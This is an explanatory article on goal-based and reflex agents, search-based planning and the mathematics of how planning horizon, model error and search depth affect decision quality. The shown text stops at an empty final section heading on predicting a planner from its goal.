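# Goal-based agents and search-based planning: how looking ahead changes what an agent does and how well it can be predicted

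## What a goal-based agent is and how it differs from a reflex agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a warehouse robot or a program that books flights. A goal-based agent, or planner, predicts where its possible actions would lead and chooses among them by comparing the predicted results with a goal. For example, a navigation program compares whole routes before recommending a turn. A reflex agent responds to the current situation without predicting results, following a rule that a programmer wrote or a mapping that it learned in training. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 18 degrees works this way.

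Lookahead usually means evaluating actions by their predicted consequences. It affects how an agent copes when its circumstances change and what an observer can predict about it. Someone who has read a reflex agent's rules can predict its next move, though perhaps not where its moves will lead. With a planner, an observer who knows only the goal may predict the final state fairly well but the route poorly, and how far this holds depends on how the planner works internally.

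### Four designs

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (2010) give the standard classification in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of their AI textbook. It has four basic designs: simple reflex, model-based reflex, goal-based and utility-based.

A simple reflex agent acts only on its current percept, which is whatever its sensors deliver at one moment. Russell and Norvig's example is an automated taxi with the rule that if the car in front is braking, the taxi brakes. The rule works only when a single percept contains everything that matters. On some older cars, a single video frame isn't enough to tell brake lights from tail lights, so a taxi behind one would brake all the time or never. A vacuum cleaner that can sense dirt but not its own location has a similar problem. If there are two squares and its rule is to move left whenever its square is clean, a machine that starts in the left square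 will never reach the right one.

A model-based reflex agent adds memory. It keeps an estimate of the parts of the world it cannot currently see, and updates that estimate using a model of how the world changes by itself and how the agent's actions change it. The agent does not look ahead, although the word "model" may suggest that it does. In Russell and Norvig's program, the update takes the old estimate, the action the agent has just taken, the new percept and the model, and returns a description of the present. An ordinary if-then rule then picks the action. A taxi of this design can work out that it is now about five miles further north because it has been driving north for five minutes, but it does not compute where another five minutes would take it.

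A goal-based agent has a goal and uses the same kind of model to predict the results of actions it has not yet taken, then checks the predicted states against the goal. At a road junction, a taxi needs to know its destination, as well as the state of the junction, to decide whether to turn left or right. Russell and Norvig concede that choosing actions this way looks less efficient than following a rule, but it makes the agent more flexible. The operator can send the taxi somewhere else by changing only the destination, whereas redirecting a reflex taxi means replacing all its turning rules, because they fit a single destination. If rain makes the brakes less effective, one correction to the model alters every decision that depends on braking.

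A goal only divides states into those that satisfy it and those that do not. Many routes get the taxi to its destination, but some are quicker, safer or cheaper. A utility-based agent gives each state a numerical score, called its utility, and chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. This lets the agent make trade-offs when goals conflict, as speed and safety do, or when it cannot be certain of reaching any of its goals. Utility-based agents look ahead in the same way as goal-based ones, so the word "planner" covers both.

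### One robot, two routes

Suppose a robot delivers parcels in a building laid out in squares, moving one square per step. The office it serves lies four squares east of the mail room, along a straight corridor. A detour to the office runs two squares north, four east and two south, eight steps in all. A laboratory opens off the detour, three steps from the mail room.

Compare three programs for controlling the robot. The reflex program has two rules: move east, and put down the parcel at the end of the corridor. The second program searches a correct map for the shortest route. The third searches an outdated map that always shows the corridor as open. On an ordinary day, all three send the robot down the corridor in four steps, and an observer could not tell them apart. Their behavior differs when the parcel is for the laboratory instead of the office, or when somebody locks a door just past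 the corridor's second square.

| Program | Ordinary day | Parcel for the laboratory | Corridor door locked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex rules | 4 steps | 4 steps, to the wrong room | Stuck at the door |
| Planner, correct map | 4 steps | 3 steps | 8 steps |
| Planner, outdated map | 4 steps | 3 steps | 12 steps if it corrects the map and replans; otherwise stuck |

The outdated map does no harm when the goal moves, because its error lies off the new route. If the parcel had been for a room missing from the map, the search would have found no route. When the door is shut, the same planner walks two steps and reaches an obstacle that is not on its map. If it records the shut door and replans, meaning it computes a new plan from where it stands, it goes back two steps and takes the eight-step detour, for a total of twelve steps. If it does not correct the map, it computes the same route through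 the door every time and behaves exactly like the reflex robot.

It also matters whether the map is too optimistic or too pessimistic. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto (2018), in *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, point out that an optimistic model tends to correct itself, because the agent tries to exploit an opportunity and finds that it does not exist. The locked door is an error of this sort. A map that lacks a newly opened shortcut is worse, because every plan built on it keeps the robot away from the place where it would discover the mistake.

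The example also shows a limit of planning with only a goal. Suppose the robot's map gives the door a probability *p* of being locked, and the robot can find out only by going there. The corridor route then takes 4 steps if the door is unlocked and 12 if it is locked, an average of 4 + 8*p*. This is less than the detour's 8 steps when *p* is below one half. A utility-based planner that minimizes expected steps will try the corridor in that case and take the detour otherwise. A planner that only tests whether the parcel is in the office has no basis for choosing between the routes, because both pass the test.

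### How search finds a plan

Search means generating and comparing possible sequences of actions. Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (2010) defines a search problem by an initial state, the actions available in each state, the result of each action, and a test for the goal. For the robot, the initial state is the mail room, the actions are its moves, the map gives the result of each move, and the goal test is whether it has reached the office.

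The search keeps a list of partial paths, called the frontier, which starts with only the starting point. It removes one path from the list and checks whether that path ends at the goal. If not, it adds every one-step extension of that path to the list and repeats. Algorithms differ mainly in which path they remove next. Breadth-first search, as Poole and Mackworth (2020) present it in *CPSC 322 — Lecture 3*, removes the path that has been on the list longest. It examines all the one-step paths before any two-step path, so the first route it finds has the fewest steps. On the robot's map, it alternates between going one square further along the corridor and one square further along the detour. If it tries the corridor first and ignores paths that double back, it reaches the office on the eighth path it examines.

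Half of that effort goes into the detour, which heads away from the office at the start. A* search (pronounced "A star") avoids much of the waste by adding an estimate of the distance still to go. In the notation of Poole and Mackworth's *Informed (Heuristic) Search*, it always removes the path *p* with the lowest value of

f(*p*) = cost(*p*) + h(*p*),

where cost(*p*) is the cost of the path so far and h(*p*), the heuristic, estimates the cheapest way from its end to the goal. A simple heuristic for the robot is the number of squares to the office, ignoring walls. The path one square down the corridor then scores 1 + 3 = 4, the next 2 + 2 = 4, and so on to the office. The first square of the detour scores 1 + 5 = 6. A* reaches the office on the fifth path it examines and never extends the detour.

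When the door is locked and the map is correct, the corridor paths run out after the second square. A* then searches the detour, where the scores rise to 8, and finds the office on the eleventh path. Breadth-first search also takes eleven paths. A* needs no fewer here because its heuristic first led it toward the locked door.

A* still returned the best route. Poole and Mackworth prove that A* finds a lowest-cost path whenever a path exists, provided that each state has a bounded number of successors, every step costs more than some fixed positive amount, and the heuristic never overestimates. Under these conditions, the frontier always contains a partial path along the best route, with a score no higher than that route's true cost. A complete but worse path is scored at its own full cost, which is higher, so A* cannot select it first. For the same reason, A* can skip large regions. In their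 example, a delivery graph whose best route costs 11, A* never enters a branch with an estimated total of 12, however large the network behind it.

In a game, the opponent chooses half the moves, so minimax search assumes that the opponent will always pick the reply that is worst for the searching player. If move A allows replies leading to positions worth 3 and 9, and move B allows replies leading to positions worth 5 and 6, minimax values A at 3 and B at 5. It plays B, even though A could lead to the best position. A refinement called alpha–beta pruning makes the same choice while examining fewer positions. Once it has valued B at 5 and found a reply to A worth 3, it can skip A's other reply, because A can't be worth more than 3.

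### Cutting the search short

A chess position has about 35 legal moves on average. Looking one move ahead therefore means considering 35 lines of play, two moves 1,225, and four moves (two by each side) about 1.5 million. At six moves the number passes 1.8 billion. Go has around 250 moves per position, which makes 3.9 billion lines at depth four. Claude Shannon, whose 1950 paper founded the study of computer chess, estimated that there are some 10¹²⁰ possible games, so no search will cover them all. In 1956 a program at Los Alamos took about 20 minutes per move to look four moves ahead, playing without bishops on a reduced board of 36 squares. Pruning and faster hardware have since let programs look much further ahead, but their search depth is still limited.

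Time also limits how much an agent can plan. In *Agent Design Space*, a chapter of their textbook, David Poole and Alan Mackworth (2023) observe that a delivery robot cannot deliberate for long about how to avoid a person in its way, since it may do better to act quickly and recover from a poor choice. In their imaginary example, the plan improves with thinking time, but delay carries a steady penalty. The agent does best to stop thinking after 2.5 time units, and past 4.3 units the result is worse than if it had acted immediately on its first guess.

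A planner has a search budget, which is the number of simulated steps or positions it may examine before acting, and a horizon, which is the number of steps ahead for which it considers consequences. Poole and Mackworth distinguish agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead, agents that look as far as some goal at an unknown distance, and agents that plan to go on forever, like the module that keeps a legged robot from falling over. An agent with a horizon of one step is called greedy or myopic.

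If the search stops before the game is over or the parcel delivered, something has to say how good the last predicted state is. That is the job of a value function. In early chess programs it was a formula that people wrote, mostly a count of the pieces. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, it has an exact definition. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis, gives the usual one. A policy, written π, is a mapping from states to probabilities of actions. The value of a state *s* under π is the total reward the agent can expect if it starts in *s* and follows π from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

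v(*s*) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Here R₁ is the reward for the next step, R₂ is the reward for the step after that, and E stands for the average over everything that might happen. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1.

With a reward of 1 on delivery and γ set to 0.9, the corridor is worth 0.9³ = 0.729 from the mail room, and the detour is worth 0.9⁷, about 0.478. If γ were 1, both would be worth 1 and the robot would have no incentive to hurry. If the robot already has the correct value of every square under the best policy, it can choose well by comparing neighbouring squares, and deeper search adds nothing. The first square of the corridor is worth 0.9² = 0.81. The first square of the detour is worth 0.9⁴, about 0.66, because the best course from there is to turn back and take the corridor, five steps in all. Real value functions, however, are estimates. Sutton and Barto write that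 with a perfect model and an imperfect value function, deeper search usually gives better decisions, and that searching to the end removes the influence of the value function. TD-Gammon, a backgammon program of the 1990s, chose better moves when it searched further, but took longer over each move.

Monte Carlo tree search spends its budget selectively. It became the leading method for Go, where programs went from weak amateur play in 2005 to grandmaster level by 2015; AlphaGo, which used a variant, defeated an 18-time world champion in 2016. The algorithm grows a tree of possible continuations from the current position by repeating four steps:

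1. Select. Starting at the current position, follow moves down the tree, preferring those that have done well so far but leaving room for those that have had few trials.
2. Expand. At the edge of the tree, add one or more new positions.
3. Evaluate. Estimate how good the new position is. The basic version plays the game out to the end with quick, simple moves and records the result. AlphaGo combined such playouts with values that it had learned.
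4. Back up. Use the result to update the average of every move on the path that led there.

A common rule for the selection step picks the move with the highest value of Q + c√(ln N / n), where Q is the move's average result so far, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the total number of trials from that position, and c is a constant that sets how much to explore. Suppose one move has won 6 of 10 trials and another has won 1 of 2. With c = 1, their scores are about 1.10 and 1.61, so the search tries the second move next, despite its lower average, because two trials are little evidence. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the best average or the most trials. After the opponent replies, it searches again, often keeping the part of the tree that is still relevant.

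Model predictive control, an engineering method common in robotics, applies the same replanning to continuous movement. The controller plans several actions over a fixed horizon, carries out only the first, observes the new state and plans again. An error in the model can therefore affect only one step before the next observation. *Bellman*, a software toolkit for this kind of reinforcement learning, uses the same structure. *Bellman* (2021) describes the planner as solving a virtual problem whose outcome is a single action in the real environment.

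Frequent replanning does not make up for a short horizon. For example, the delivery robot might have a correct map that shows the locked door, a horizon of three steps, and a value function that counts the squares to the office and ignores walls. The best square it can reach in three steps is the one in front of the door, which is two squares from the office by that count. The robot goes there, plans again on the next step, finds nothing better within reach, and stays. A horizon of seven steps would have been enough for its search to include the far end of the detour. An accurate value function would also have been enough, because it would have put the square at the door ten steps from the office.

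### Planning when acting and planning in training

The planning described so far happens when the agent has to act, which Sutton and Barto call decision-time planning. The computation begins when the agent meets a new state and produces one action, and the agent typically discards most of the results. They contrast this with background planning, in which the agent uses simulated experience to improve a stored policy or value function for many states at once, then looks up the answer when it has to act. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* cites MuZero, which runs a tree search on a learned model before every move, as an example of decision-time planning, and Dyna and Dreamer as systems that use their models to train.

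After each real step, a Dyna agent updates its estimate of how good that action was and records what happened in its model. It then picks a number of remembered situations, looks up in its model what followed, and learns from those outcomes as though they had just occurred. Sutton and Barto tested Dyna in a maze of 47 squares. Without simulated steps, the agent needed about 25 trips to find a near-optimal route. With five simulated steps per real step, it needed about five trips, and with fifty, it needed three. The agent stores what it learns as a table of action values and usually takes the action with the highest value.

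The delivery robot could work this way too. Overnight, it simulates thousands of trips on its map and stores the best direction to move from each square. The next morning, it follows the stored directions without predicting anything. This makes it a reflex agent by the definitions above, even though planning produced all its rules. If somebody locks the corridor door, it fails as a reflex agent would, because the stored directions still point east until the robot corrects its map and runs enough simulations to reverse them. A robot that plans at decision time can use the corrected map on its next step. Researchers have since built formal tests of adaptation based on this difference.

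The choice between a goal-based agent and a reflex agent often depends on when there is time for computation. Poole and Mackworth distinguish offline reasoning, which an agent completes before it has to act, from online reasoning, which it does between observing and acting. Their delivery robot plans its day offline and deals online with the people it meets in the corridors. Sutton and Barto recommend planning at decision time when fast responses are unnecessary, as in chess, and in the background when the agent must respond at once. Designers can also turn a planner into a reflex agent by running the slow planner many times and training a policy to copy its choices, a technique called behavioural cloning.

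The difference between a reflex agent and a planner is one of degree. At one end, an agent follows a rule that nobody derived from any prediction, and at the other, it searches from scratch at every step. Most working systems lie in between. A chess program that searches a few moves ahead and then applies a learned value function combines lookahead with the stored results of earlier experience. Even comparing the values of the possible next states is decision-time planning, though Sutton and Barto call it an almost degenerate case. They describe their Dyna agent as "always reactive and always deliberative" because it responds at once to what it senses while planning continues in the background.

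The ability to pursue different goals also doesn't show that an agent plans by search. Reinforcement learning researchers train goal-conditioned policies, which take the goal as an input along with the current state. A robot with such a policy could go to the laboratory when told to, without searching, if its training had covered similar journeys.

Behaviour in familiar conditions also reveals little about whether an agent plans. In principle, a table that lists an action for every possible history of percepts could reproduce any planner's behaviour exactly. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no such table will exist. Smaller stored policies do exist, and they can act like planners within the range of their training. Planning also occurs in networks that nobody built to plan.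 *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looks for it inside one such network.

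## Mathematical results on looking further ahead with an imperfect model

An agent's full horizon is the whole period over which its performance is judged. If a planner has a correct model and can search completely, planning over the full horizon finds the plan with the highest true value, which planning over a shorter horizon can at best equal. When the model is only an estimate, this guarantee fails, and a shorter horizon sometimes gives better decisions.

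### Planning with a correct model

Even with a correct model, looking an extra step ahead doesn't always help. Suppose action A gives rewards of 1, 0 and 10 over three steps, while action B gives 0, 5 and 0. An agent that looks one step ahead chooses A. With two steps it chooses B (5 against 1), and with three it chooses A again (11 against 5). The two-step agent gets less reward in total than the other two, although it looks further ahead than the one-step agent.

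Researchers often set the horizon through the discount factor γ instead of a fixed number of steps. They treat 1/(1 − γ) as the length of the horizon, so a γ of 0.9 corresponds to 10 steps and 0.99 to 100. Rewards beyond the horizon still count a little. In any problem with finitely many states and actions, there is a value of γ above which the best policy stops changing. Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, call it the Blackwell discount factor. With a correct model, raising γ above this value takes more computing time without improving the policy.

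How much an agent loses by planning only a few steps ahead depends on the problem. Jiang, Singh and Tewari, in *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, identified several features that limit the loss. One is that the choice of action has little effect on the probabilities of the next state. For example, if a website's recommendation today has no effect on who visits tomorrow, the site can choose each recommendation for its immediate result and lose nothing.

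### The optimizer's curse

Most agents have to estimate their model from limited experience, so their predictions contain errors. A planner then picks the option with the highest predicted value, which favours options whose value is overestimated. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose an agent compares *N* plans that are all worth exactly 0. Its estimate of each plan has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. Any single estimate is right on average, but the highest one is not. Its average is

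E[max] = *N* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)^(*N*−1) d*x*,

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ(*x*) is the probability that an estimate falls below *x*. The power *N* − 1 appears because all the other estimates have to fall below the winner. The formula gives 0.56 for two plans, about 1.5 for 10 and about 2.5 for 100. An observer who takes the planner's own forecast at face value will therefore expect too much, and the more plans the agent compared, the greater the disappointment.

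In this example the agent loses nothing by its choice, because all the plans are equally good. It does lose when some estimates are more reliable than others. If there is also a plan that the agent knows is worth exactly 1, that plan is the best choice, but the agent will reject it whenever one of the noisy estimates exceeds 1. The agent makes this mistake more often as it considers more noisy plans, from 16% of the time with one to 82% with 10 and almost always with 100.

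The standard remedy is to move each estimate toward the average in proportion to its unreliability. If the true values of plans have variance τ² and the errors have variance σ², the agent should keep only a fraction τ²/(τ² + σ²) of each estimate's distance from the average. In the example, the noisy plans all have the same true value, so the fraction is zero and the agent takes the sure plan. If every plan has the same prior average and the same two variances, this correction leaves the ranking unchanged and only makes the forecast less extreme.

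An agent that looks further ahead compares more plans. With two actions per step, there are 1,048,576 sequences of 20 steps. If their prediction errors were independent, the best-looking sequence would be overrated by nearly five standard deviations of that error. Sequences that share steps also share errors, so the real figure is lower, but the error in each prediction tends to grow with the number of steps. Choosing the option that looks best also contributes to the over-optimization of proxy goals, where the error is in the goal instead of the model.

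### A bound on the loss from planning

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, worked out how the benefit of a longer planning horizon trades off against the errors of an estimated model. Their agent knows the rewards but not where its actions lead. It observes *n* sampled outcomes of every action in every state and uses their frequencies as its model. It then computes the best policy as though this model were correct.

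The analysis keeps two discount factors apart. The problem fixes γ_eval, which determines how much later rewards count when somebody scores the agent. The agent may plan with a smaller γ. The planning loss is the gap between the true value of the best policy and the true value of the policy that the agent computes, taken at the state where the gap is largest. Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

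planning loss ≤ (γ_eval − γ) / [(1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)] · R_max + 2R_max / (1 − γ)² · √[(1/2*n*) · log(2|S||A||Π_{R,γ}| / δ)].

The remaining symbols are:

- R_max, the upper limit on the reward for one step, with no reward below zero.
- |S| and |A|, the numbers of states and actions.
- |Π_{R,γ}|, the number of policies that could be optimal for the reward function R and the discount factor γ, if the transition probabilities could be anything at all.
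- δ, the chance that the guarantee fails. The logarithm is the natural one.

The first term is the loss from using a short horizon. It equals R_max times the difference between the true horizon, 1/(1 − γ_eval), and the planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so each step added to the planning horizon reduces this loss by R_max. The second term is the loss from using an estimated model. It falls with the square root of the number of samples, rises with the square of the planning horizon, and also rises with the number of policies that must be distinguished using the data.

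The number of policies that can be optimal depends on γ. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters, so exactly one policy can be optimal unless there are ties, and errors about where actions lead cannot mislead the agent. Raising γ can add policies to the set of possible optimal policies but never removes any. If the highest reward is not available in every state, then for γ close enough to 1 the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| policies. With 10 states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024.

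Jiang and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a statistical model with too much freedom fits the noise in its data. Their proof is also closely related to the optimizer's curse. It bounds the chance that any one policy looks much better or worse in the estimated model than it really is, then adds up those chances over all the policies in the set. The bound on the error therefore grows with the number of policies the planner chooses among.

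As a numerical example, we use 10 states, two actions, R_max = 1, δ = 0.05 and γ_eval = 0.9, which gives a true horizon of 10 steps. We conservatively count all 1,024 policies for every planning horizon longer than one step.

| Planning horizon | Cost of short horizon | Cost of estimated model, *n* = 1,000 | Bound, *n* = 1,000 | Bound, *n* = 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step (γ = 0) | 9.0 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
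| 3 steps (γ = 0.67) | 7.0 | 1.5 | 8.5 | 7.7 |
| 6 steps (γ = 0.83) | 4.0 | 5.9 | 9.9 | 7.0 |
| 10 steps (γ = 0.9) | 0 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 8.3 |

The bound is lowest at a horizon of about three steps with 1,000 samples of each action in each state, and at about six steps with 4,000. If the number of policies stays fixed, the horizon that minimizes the bound grows with the square root of the number of samples, so doubling that horizon takes four times the data.

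The numerical bounds are very loose. No policy can lose more than 10 in this problem, so a bound of 16.5 is uninformative, and even the bound of 8.5 requires 20,000 observations of a world with 10 states. The theorem gives a reason why an intermediate horizon might be best, but a designer cannot use it to choose one.

The simulations are more persuasive than the theorem. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with 10 states and two actions, all with γ_eval = 0.99. For each problem, they drew 1,000 data sets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 trajectories of 10 random moves. The best planning discount was, on average, between about 0.4 and 0.65, which gives a horizon of roughly two or three steps in a task with a true horizon of 100. The best horizon grew with the amount of data in almost every problem. The theorem guarantees almost nothing at these sample sizes. With 50 trajectories,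 there are about 25 samples per action and state, and the bound on the loss is 99.7 out of a possible 100. The measured losses were no more than about 5 in the problem whose results they plot.

They found the same pattern in a planner with a correct model but a limited search budget. The planner used Monte Carlo tree search on RockSample, a benchmark in which a rover looks for valuable rocks. Monte Carlo tree search samples possible futures, so its predictions of even the next few steps are estimates. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated trajectories per decision, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth rose with the number of trajectories.

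An agent can also choose its horizon from its own data. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two and scored the result on the third, rotating the parts. The horizon chosen this way did nearly as well as the best fixed horizon at every data size. *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) studies an agent that faces a series of related tasks and starts each one with a model based on the earlier ones. The better this starting model is, the further ahead the agent can usefully plan from a few new observations.

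### How errors build up along a plan

A planner that looks several steps ahead feeds its own predictions back into its model. If it misjudges where the first action leads, it predicts the second step from the wrong place. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, prove a limit on the resulting error for an agent that follows a fixed policy for *H* steps and then applies a value function:

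|V̂_H(*s*) − V_H(*s*)| ≤ K · Σ γ^(*t*+1) · E[W(*s_t*)], summed from *t* = 0 to *H* − 1.

Here V̂_H(*s*) is the value that the estimated model predicts from state *s*, and V_H(*s*) is the value from the same calculation with the true model. W(*s_t*) measures the error in the model's one-step prediction from the state reached after *t* steps. If the world and the model are both deterministic, this error is the distance between the predicted next state and the real one. K is the highest rate at which the predicted value can change between nearby states.

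If the one-step error is 1 everywhere and γ is 0.9, the sum is 0.9 for one step, 3.7 for five steps and 7.9 for 20. It never exceeds 9, because discounting shrinks the later terms. However, K can be very large. For a robot near the top of a staircase, for example, a position error of a few centimetres is the difference between walking normally and falling.

Since the model's one-step error varies from state to state, the best horizon does too. Xiao and colleagues built a maze of four rooms and gave the learning agent a model that was perfect in three of them and completely wrong in the fourth. When a method used the model with the same horizon everywhere, its value estimates diverged. Their method learns how much error accumulates over each horizon from each state, and gives less weight to horizons with more error. It used long horizons in the three rooms where the model was perfect and short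 ones in the fourth, and it learned more efficiently than both the fixed-horizon method and one that used no model.

Repeated prediction causes further problems for neural networks that learn to predict an environment, often called world models. *HaM-World* (2026) describes how the predicted states can become so similar that different plans seem to lead to the same outcome. The predicted states can also move outside the range of the training data, where the network's estimates of reward are unreliable.

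The researchers trained a planner with a horizon of six steps on simulated control tasks. They then changed only the horizon and measured the total reward on four of the tasks:

| Task | 6 steps | Best horizon tested | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Make a two-legged cheetah run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
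| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

Planning 20 steps ahead instead of six reduced the reward on three of the four tasks and made each decision three to five times slower. On the finger task, where the reward fell by 86%, the model's prediction error grew from 0.7 after three steps to 11.6 after 20. The planner still chose each action based on a 20-step plan, even though it replanned after every real step and never carried out a whole plan.

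Model error may not be the whole explanation. The planner tries random action sequences and refines the best ones, and it appears to have used the same number of samples at every horizon. A 20-step plan has more than three times as many actions to get right as a six-step plan, so the longer search would have covered the possible plans less thoroughly. MuZero, which also searches a learned model, has performed worse in some tests when it searched more.

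### When the agent cannot see the whole state

The agents in these theorems know which state they are in, whereas a real robot's sensors may give the same reading in two different rooms. Lefebvre and Durand generated 10,000 random problems with 10 states and merged the states into eight, six, four, two or one distinguishable observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell discount factor tended to be lower, meaning that looking further ahead stopped making a difference sooner. With a single observation, a horizon of one step was optimal.

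Lefebvre and Durand also prove part of the reason for this. Merging states never increases how much actions influence what the agent observes next, and an agent with less influence over its future gains less by planning for it. But the simulated agents reacted only to their latest observation. An agent with memory, like the model-based designs described earlier, could sometimes work out which of the merged states it was in, and a longer horizon might then help again.

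In a second experiment, they trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart while adding noise to the sensor readings. Without noise, the longest horizon worked best. With moderate noise, shorter horizons could do better, and with heavy noise no agent learned the task. These agents did not look ahead when they acted. The discount factor only set how far into the future an action's results counted during training, so the experiment supports a short horizon in training but does not directly test search at decision time.

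### Games in which deeper search gives worse play

In chess and similar games, the program knows the rules exactly, so its model is perfect, but its value function is not. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Pathology*, Don Beal analysed a simple mathematical model of minimax in 1980 and found that the values passed up the tree were somewhat less trustworthy than direct evaluations. This contradicted programmers' long-held assumption that deeper search would reduce the harm from the value function's errors.

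Nau (1980) independently proved a stronger result in *Pathology on Game Trees*. In his games, every position is a win for one side or the other under perfect play. A player in a winning position has *m* moves that keep the win and *n* that lose it, while every move from a losing position loses. The evaluation function makes independent random errors. As the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the probability of choosing a correct move tends to *m*/(*m* + *n*), the same as for a player moving at random. This holds for nearly every such evaluation function and for all but finitely many combinations of *m* and *n*.

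In the simplest case, the program chooses between one right and one wrong move, using an evaluation function that reports only "win" or "loss" and is right 90% of the time. If the program looks one move ahead and settles ties by tossing a coin, it picks the right move 90% of the time. If it looks two moves ahead, it scores each move by evaluating the opponent's two possible replies. After the right move, both replies leave the program winning, but minimax scores the move as a win only if both evaluations are correct, which has probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After the wrong move, one reply leaves the program losing and the other leaves it winning. Minimax correctly scores this move as a loss unless it evaluates the losing reply wrongly and the winning one correctly, so it is right with probability 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.91. The program therefore picks the right move 86% of the time.

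Repeating the calculation gives 77% for a search of four moves, 67% for six, 59% for eight and 53% for ten. According to Nau, the figure falls because deeper searches more often give all the available moves the same score, so the program has to choose at random.

Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, studied which features of a game produce this pathology. They found it most pronounced under three conditions:

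- There are many moves per position. With 10 replies instead of two, all 10 evaluations must be right for minimax to recognize a safe win, and the probability of that in the example above falls from 81% to 35%.
- Nearby positions have little in common, so a good position is often one move away from a lost one.
- The evaluation function is coarse, with few distinct values, and therefore produces many ties.

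Chess meets the condition on branching, with about 35 moves per position, but it mostly avoids the pathology because it does not meet the other two. A player who loses a queen for nothing will be worse off in most of the positions that follow, so a search that samples many of them gets consistent evidence of the mistake. *Lookahead Pathology in Real-Time Path-Finding*, a 2006 paper by Bulitko and Luštrek, reports that this dependence between nearby positions is the most common explanation for why real games avoid the pathology. Chess programs also use finely graded evaluations. *Pathology in Heuristic Search* (2008) adds that a realistic mathematical model of the evaluation errors is enough to remove the pathology. Lines of play that end in checkmate also help, because their values contain no error.

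Nau and colleagues still found positions where looking ahead does harm in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. *Thinking Too Much* treats this pathology as a practical problem for programs that search for routes on a map.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2024) show in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* that Monte Carlo tree search can fail in the same way, even though it averages results instead of taking the best and worst values. They generated artificial games in which a player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses with a fixed probability, which they call the critical rate. This rate ranges from 0, where no move is a mistake, to 1, where only one move is safe.

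They ran the search on 500 games for each combination of settings, with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations. They drew position scores from the real distribution of evaluations by Stockfish, a leading chess program. When the critical rate was 1, more search eventually led to worse decisions under every setting they tried. At 0.9, the effect was clearest in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored widely. At 0.5, it almost disappeared.

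The averaging causes this. Take a game with two moves per position and a critical rate of 1. Deep in the tree, the first player is winning in about two thirds of the positions where that player moves next and one third of those where the opponent does. These proportions are the same below the right move and below the wrong one, so a search that spreads its effort evenly gets nearly equal averages for both moves, even if it evaluates every position correctly.

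Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that this happens at a critical rate of 1 if the exploration constant *c* is at least √(*N*³ / (2 log *N*)), where *N* is the number of positions in the search tree. For a tree of 1,000 positions, that is about 8,500, compared with *c* = 1 in the earlier worked example of the selection rule. The theorem therefore covers only a search that explores with almost no regard for the estimated values of moves. The problem also appeared in experiments at much lower values of *c*.

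Nguyen and Ramanujan also measured critical rates in chess, using deep Stockfish searches to decide who was winning. In 40–50% of the positions they sampled, more than nine tenths of the alternatives to the best move changed the winner. By this measure, much of chess resembles the artificial games in which deeper search led to worse moves, but chess programs have improved greatly by searching deeper. A likely reason is that each position's score was drawn separately in the artificial games. An evaluation function that misjudges one chess position will usually misjudge its neighbours similarly, so the errors in a real search follow a different pattern. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether the pathology occurs outside artificial games.

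### From theorems to real agents

Nau's theorem refutes the claim that deeper search always helps by providing a class of counterexamples. Researchers can find out how often a real agent will meet such a case only by testing particular games and tasks. The theorem also concerns the limit as search depth increases, and a program that looks eight moves ahead may be far from that limit.

The planning-horizon bound is an upper limit on the loss, so an agent can do well even when the bound is high. The bound also assumes that the agent has sampled every action in every state equally often. A working robot collects most of its data along its usual routes, so its model will be good there and poor elsewhere. A robot that corrects its model as it goes, as the parcel robot did at the locked door, can also recover from errors that would persist in a policy computed once from fixed data.

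The theorem is too optimistic in another respect, because it assumes that the agent's model can represent any transition probabilities. Under that assumption, the loss from using an estimated model shrinks toward zero as the data grow. Suppose the parcel robot's map cannot record that a door is open in the morning and locked in the afternoon. More experience would improve the robot's estimate of how often the door is locked, but its predictions for a particular hour would stay wrong, and long plans through the door would stay unreliable.

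For these reasons, designers have to measure how much lookahead suits a particular agent. Nguyen and Ramanujan recommend plotting decision quality against the search budget before deploying a system widely, and Jiang and colleagues' method of holding back part of the data can help choose the horizon. Either test can mislead if the agent later moves into a region where its model is worse, like the fourth room of Xiao and colleagues' maze.

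## Arguments about predicting a planner from its goal

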